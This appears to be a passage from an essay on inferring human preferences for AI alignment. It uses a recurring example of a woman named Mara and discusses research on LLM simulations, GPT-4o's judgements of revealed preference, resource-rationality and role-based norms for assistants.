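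*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) describes a related difficulty in simulating negotiations. It distinguishes a *solver*, which looks for the best answer, from a *sampler*, which should reproduce the range of things people would do, including conceding late and failing to agree. It warns that simulated negotiations can take varied paths and still all end the same way. Someone who ran many simulated reflections might likewise mistake a model's tendency to reach the same conclusion for agreement among Mara's idealized selves.

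One remedy is to use people's own reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) predicted how likely people were to buy a product, and adding information from the reasons they had given reduced the average error by 28%. Mara's own account of why she stays up would probably improve a simulation of her, but she may give a different account at breakfast than at eleven at night.

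### Have language models absorbed our judgements about error?

A defender of these methods could reply that language models have already learned the normative assumptions that Theorem 1 requires, because human writing is full of them. In novels, advice columns and apologies, writers often distinguish what someone wanted from what she did because she was drunk, frightened or misinformed. A model trained on such writing would presumably infer that Mara wants more sleep, and give little weight to the possibility that she wants to be exhausted.

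Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives this reply some support. People had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain item. For example, taking one sweet over two others offered together suggests a stronger liking than taking it when there was no alternative. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to any rational model's in the comparison. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise suggests that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, by imitating how people write.

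This is a good answer to the degenerate decompositions. The theorem still holds, because the assumptions come from what people have written about one another rather than from Mara's behaviour, but that need not matter to a developer who wants a usable machine.

The reply is weaker on the cases that divide people. The experiment shows that people agree about what a sensible person's choices reveal, but none of its 47 choices involved temptation or a false belief, so it doesn't show that they agree about which choices are mistakes. People who judged the woman near the doughnut shop, for example, were almost evenly split. A model trained on what all of them write could report both opinions, but if it has to act on one, its developers or the person writing the prompt must decide whose judgement counts. Even their small choices can matter. GPT-4o's correlation with people's ranking of the sweets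 was 0.97 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.65 without it.

People can also share a mistake. Liu and colleagues note that people interpret one another as nearly rational, even though people's choices often aren't. If a model has learned that habit, it may take Mara's eight evenings of television out of ten as evidence that she prefers television. Agreeing with most people would then make the model less accurate about what she wants.

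### Relying on roles instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that we should rely less on inferring preferences. It favours modelling people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. An observer who assumes this gives more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, and so idealizes people by connecting their preferences with "how we would act if we were more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". The paper suggests that this assumption may avoid the problem with simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It makes the degenerate decompositions implausible, but it doesn't obviously favour either reading of the evening cigarette, because Mara may have thought carefully both times.

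The paper also proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then acts. This weighing may leave some options unranked, so a machine using the model wouldn't have to invent a common scale for Mara's pleasure and her health. The paper suggests using language models to supply the meanings of evaluative concepts within this structure, but describes them as poor models of people on their own.

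It mainly proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. This would easily resolve the television case. A shop assistant shouldn't claim that a product has a feature the listing doesn't mention, and we can agree on that without a theory of the customer's errors or her idealized self. Many people who disagree about what is good for Mara could accept that rule.

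But some roles raise the earlier questions again because, as the paper itself explains, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. Suppose Mara tells her assistant at breakfast never to order cigarettes, then tells it at eleven to order some. People could agree on a rule that an instruction given in advance binds the assistant until the next morning. An advantage of this rule is that Mara can know about it beforehand and choose an assistant that follows a different one. But the rule still lets Mara at breakfast overrule Mara at eleven, and the people negotiating it have to decide whether she should be able to.
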